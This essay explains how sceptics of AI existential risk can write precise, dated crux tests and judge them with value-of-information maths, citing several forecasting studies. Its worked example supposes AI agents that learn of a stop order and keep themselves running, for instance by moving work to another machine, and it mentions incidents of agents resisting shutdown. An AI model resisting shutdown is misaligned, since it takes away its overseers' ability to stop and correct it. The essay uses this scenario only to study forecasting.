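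Both groups in that study also wanted to know what people like themselves would come to think. The sceptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who work on giving AI the right aims, would halve their estimates of the risk by 2030. If they did, the median concerned participant would go from 25% to 6%, and the median sceptic's estimate wouldn't change. Two of the five, Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, are now warning that the danger is close, so the other three would probably all have to halve theirs. It is reasonable to follow well-informed peers, who may have noticed something, but if every superforecaster waits for the others to change their minds, none of them will.

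### One sceptic writes a test

Ruth, an invented sceptic, is an engineer at a power station. She puts the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.5%, and her brother Owen puts it at 20%. When he asks what would change her mind, she says, "AI becoming dangerous." This is a poor test because it doesn't describe an event, and it has no date and no one to judge whether it has been met. Owen thinks AI became dangerous in July 2026, but Ruth could keep saying "not yet" indefinitely.

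*A sceptic can start with the step they doubt most.* Ruth expects very capable AI within twenty years, and since the attack on Hugging Face she accepts that it can pursue aims nobody gave it. For each step, she asks what her estimate would be if that step were settled against her. It would rise most if she learned that people couldn't stop an AI that had gone wrong, because she has worked with emergency stops all her life and trusts them.

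*A usable test needs an observable event and a date.* The OpenAI incident didn't settle whether agents can defy an order to stop, so Ruth writes, "By the end of 2028, AI agents at a leading company keep running for 24 hours after staff order them to stop."

*A usable test needs wording and a judge that the sceptic has agreed on with somebody who disagrees.* Ruth and Owen list the companies by name. They both trust METR, so its published finding will decide the result. If METR doesn't investigate a reported case, each of them will choose one judge, and those two will choose a third. They also agree that the test is void if the companies won't let outsiders see the records, because otherwise a company's silence would count as evidence that nothing had happened.

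A few words in the criteria can decide whether a test is useful. In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) had language models write cruxes for questions on a prediction market, where the price of a bet serves as the crowd's probability. They scored each crux by how far the price moved around the time its answer became known. One market was on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be back by 31 December. One model asked whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another asked whether they would both arrest and charge one. The police arrested two suspects on 25 October, and the price moved sharply. The charges came four days later, after traders had already reacted to the arrests. The first crux scored 0.135 bits and the second 0.002.

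Other news can move a price on the same day, so a single score like this proves little. But Ruth has the same timing problem, because she would have read most of the story in the newspapers long before METR finished a full inquiry. So she decides that an interim report will count.

*A usable test includes the sceptic's estimate of the risk if the event happens and if it doesn't, and the weighted average of the two matches today's estimate.* Ruth gives the event a 10% chance. She first writes that she would go to 3% if it happened and stay at 0.5% if it didn't. But 0.10 × 3% + 0.90 × 0.5% is 0.75%, not the 0.5% she says she believes today. Two more years in which ever more agents obeyed orders to stop would reassure her a little, so she lowers the second figure to 0.4%. The first figure must then be 1.4% for the average to be 0.5%. It should allow for anything else likely to follow such an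 incident, such as strict new laws.

*A sceptic can check a test by describing the mildest event that would meet it and asking whether that event would change their estimate.* For example, an agent might set up a program that restarts its work after a crash. If staff then stopped the agent and the program restarted it without anyone noticing until Monday, that would meet Ruth's wording but wouldn't worry her at all. She thinks six in ten qualifying events would be like this. Her 1.4% was therefore a weighted average of 3% for an alarming case and 0.4% for a harmless one (0.4 × 3% + 0.6 × 0.4% ≈ 1.4%).

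Ruth adds that the agents must have learned of the order and then acted to keep running. This cuts the chance of a "yes" from 10% to 4%. A "yes" would now move her estimate to 3% and a "no" would move it to 0.4%, so the weighted average is still about 0.5% (0.04 × 3% + 0.96 × 0.4%). The mildest event that now counts is an agent that reads the order, moves its work to another machine and runs until staff find it the next day. Ruth decides that this would still raise her estimate to 2%, so she keeps the wording.

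The stricter test is less likely to produce a "yes", but it is worth about twice as much. *Value of information* measures how much uncertainty a person can expect the answer to a question to remove. For an estimate *p* and a test with probability *q* of a "yes", Dai and colleagues define it as

value = H(*p*) − *q* × H(*p* if yes) − (1 − *q*) × H(*p* if no)

where H(*x*) = −*x* log₂ *x* − (1 − *x*) log₂(1 − *x*). H is zero for somebody who is certain and one bit for somebody at 50%. At 0.5%, Ruth has only about 0.045 bits of uncertainty to lose. She can expect the loose test to remove about 2% of that and the strict one about 4%. In the 2023 study, the best question for the median sceptic would have removed about 9.5%, and the best for the median concerned participant about 5.3%. Even a good test leaves most of the uncertainty in place.

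Owen gives the strict version a 40% chance of happening. His risk estimate would rise to 23% if it happened and fall to 18% if it didn't, and the weighted average of these is his present 20%. To see whether the test should bring him and Ruth closer, they need one probability that combines his 40% with her 4%. Rosenberg and colleagues multiply the two people's odds and take the square root. Ruth's odds are 1 to 24 and Owen's are 2 to 3, so the product is 1/36 and the square root is 1/6, which is a probability of one in seven. The gap between their risk estimates is now 19.5 percentage points. It would be 20 after a "yes" and 17.6 after a "no", which averages to about 17.9 when weighted by the combined probability.

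The test should therefore close about 8% of the gap. In the 2023 study, the METR question would have closed about 5% for a typical pair. Here too, most of the change would come from the more worried person, Owen, lowering his estimate if the answer is "no". A "yes" would leave Ruth and Owen slightly further apart in percentage points, but Owen's estimate would be about eight times hers instead of forty.

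*A usable test includes what you would do differently after the result.* Ruth opposes a law that would make companies pass an outside test of their shutdown procedures before each release. She promises to support it if the answer is yes. Owen gives money every month to a campaign for a pause, and he will halve his donation if the answer is no. Some sceptics will have nothing to write here. One in the 2023 study thought a 1% chance that most of humanity would die called for the same policies as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". Moving from 1% to 3% wouldn't change anything that person did, and they would learn more from a test of which policies work.

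Ruth's finished version reads:

> By 31 December 2028, AI agents at one of the companies on our list will learn that staff have ordered them to stop, will act to keep themselves running, and will succeed for at least 24 hours. METR decides whether this has happened, and an interim report is enough. If METR doesn't investigate, our panel of three decides. If the companies refuse access to both, the test is void. I give this prediction a 4% chance of coming true. If it does, I will put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 3% and support the shutdown law. If it doesn't, I will put the risk at 0.4%.

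### Precise and worthless

Even a carefully worded question is a poor test if its answer has no bearing on anybody's reasons for their view. Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether the American economy would grow by an average of at least 4% a year, after inflation, between 2023 and 2030. Government statisticians will publish the answer, and hardly anybody will dispute it. But whether or not the economy grew that fast, the median concerned participant would put the risk at 25% and the median sceptic would put it at 0.10%.

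More than half of each group thought the question was irrelevant. Many didn't think growth had much to do with the danger, and one pointed out that fast growth might mean either that AI was obedient enough to be useful or that it was becoming more powerful. Many also thought 4% growth wouldn't be very surprising, since the economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s. A question about whether the government would require tests of AI before its release did no better. Writing down the two conditional estimates takes a minute, so it makes sense to do that before spending an afternoon on the criteria.

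Others will object that Ruth's 0.5% is false precision. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI comes mainly from ignorance rather than chance, so a single probability isn't always the best way to express it. If you know that a die has a star on one side and might have one on three others, you could reasonably give 1/6 as your confidence of rolling a star and 4/6 as the extent to which a star is possible. CSET calls the first figure belief and the second plausibility.

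Ruth could similarly write that the risk is between 0.1% and 5%, and say where each end would move after a "yes". This would be more candid about how little she knows. But the averaging check, which exposed the mistake in her first draft, doesn't apply directly to ranges.

### Looking for cruxes without asking for them

Ruth found her crux by asking herself what her opinion depends on, and she may have been wrong about it. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can identify their own cruxes. They had models forecast the same event many times. They counted a factual question as a crux if the forecasts took different sides on it and its answer might have changed the conclusion. Then they asked a model to predict those questions.

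The events were 59 games in an American college basketball tournament, with nine forecasts each, and 15 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, nearly all with 30 forecasts. Before a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, for instance, the model predicted that its forecasts would disagree about whether free throws would be decisive. One actual disagreement was over whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

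Reber and colleagues sorted the predicted and actual cruxes into groups with the same meaning and counted the groups that contained both kinds. In basketball, 13% did, compared with 39% when they shuffled the labels "predicted" and "actual" at random. For the Metaculus questions, the figures were 40% and 71%. Scores this far below chance mean the two lists were about systematically different things. Reading the cruxes off a single finished forecast brought the basketball result much closer to chance, at 19% compared with 25%.

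The models that made the predictions were mostly small. On Metaculus, they also weren't given the web searches behind the forecasts, although in basketball they had all the same reports. Every crux counted equally, so some of those the models missed may have been trivial. Reber and colleagues consider the direction of the result firm but not its size. The models in CruxBench also did poorly. On 293 market questions, the best model averaged 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a moment picked at random and 0.129 for the best moment in hindsight. Stronger models have come out since, and neither study tested people.

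A sceptic can still borrow the method. Ruth could write out her reasons on five different days without looking at the earlier versions, then see which assumptions changed and whether her estimate changed with them. She would miss any assumption she makes every time. Her trust in emergency stops, the point she and Owen disagree about, may be one of those.

Comparing different people's arguments can reveal such assumptions. *Why They Disagree* (revised September 2026) does this with 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast. Two language models separately break each guest's argument into premises, and a third combines their work. On existential risk, the paper finds 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. It pairs the optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from other speakers and classes 82% of the pairs as contradictory. Among those, it looks for root disagreements, which would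 remain even if the speakers settled all the others.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from how often speakers used it |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40% | 29% |
| Forecasts | 26% | 11% |
| Present facts | 19% | 39% |
| Values | 11% | 17% |

Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable. Their root disagreements were about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether many good AIs could make a failure recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures is evidence about disasters that allow no second chance. Four other disagreements followed from the one about gradual progress.

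Few of the root disagreements were about values, which is encouraging for anyone who writes tests. But the guests on one podcast aren't a fair sample of either side, and the models had to supply at least one unstated premise for most of the arguments in the collection. (Two human reviewers checked 200 of the arguments and had no reservations about 196.) The method also finds disagreements, which are cruxes only if somebody's conclusion depends on them. LeCun may think that good AIs will protect us from bad ones, but he hasn't said that he would become more worried if they failed to.

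Some disagreements may be broader than any single premise. Field sorts the experts in his survey into those who see AI as a controllable tool, like other software, and those who see future AI as an uncontrollable agent, more like a new species. The first group tended to want AGI sooner and knew less about AI safety research. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

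Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. It may, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety. About a tenth of his respondents worked in AI safety, most of them recruited through the fellowship on which he ran the survey. They would be well informed and worried even if knowledge and worry were unrelated among everyone else.

Field tested the idea more directly by giving each respondent one of four short texts at random. Three were warnings about the dangers of technology, including one by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed, and the differences between the texts weren't statistically significant. Only 87 people got that far, or about 22 for each text, so the survey could have missed a modest effect, and reading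 for under five minutes is a weak substitute for knowing a subject. He didn't ask either group what would make them switch to the other picture of AI.
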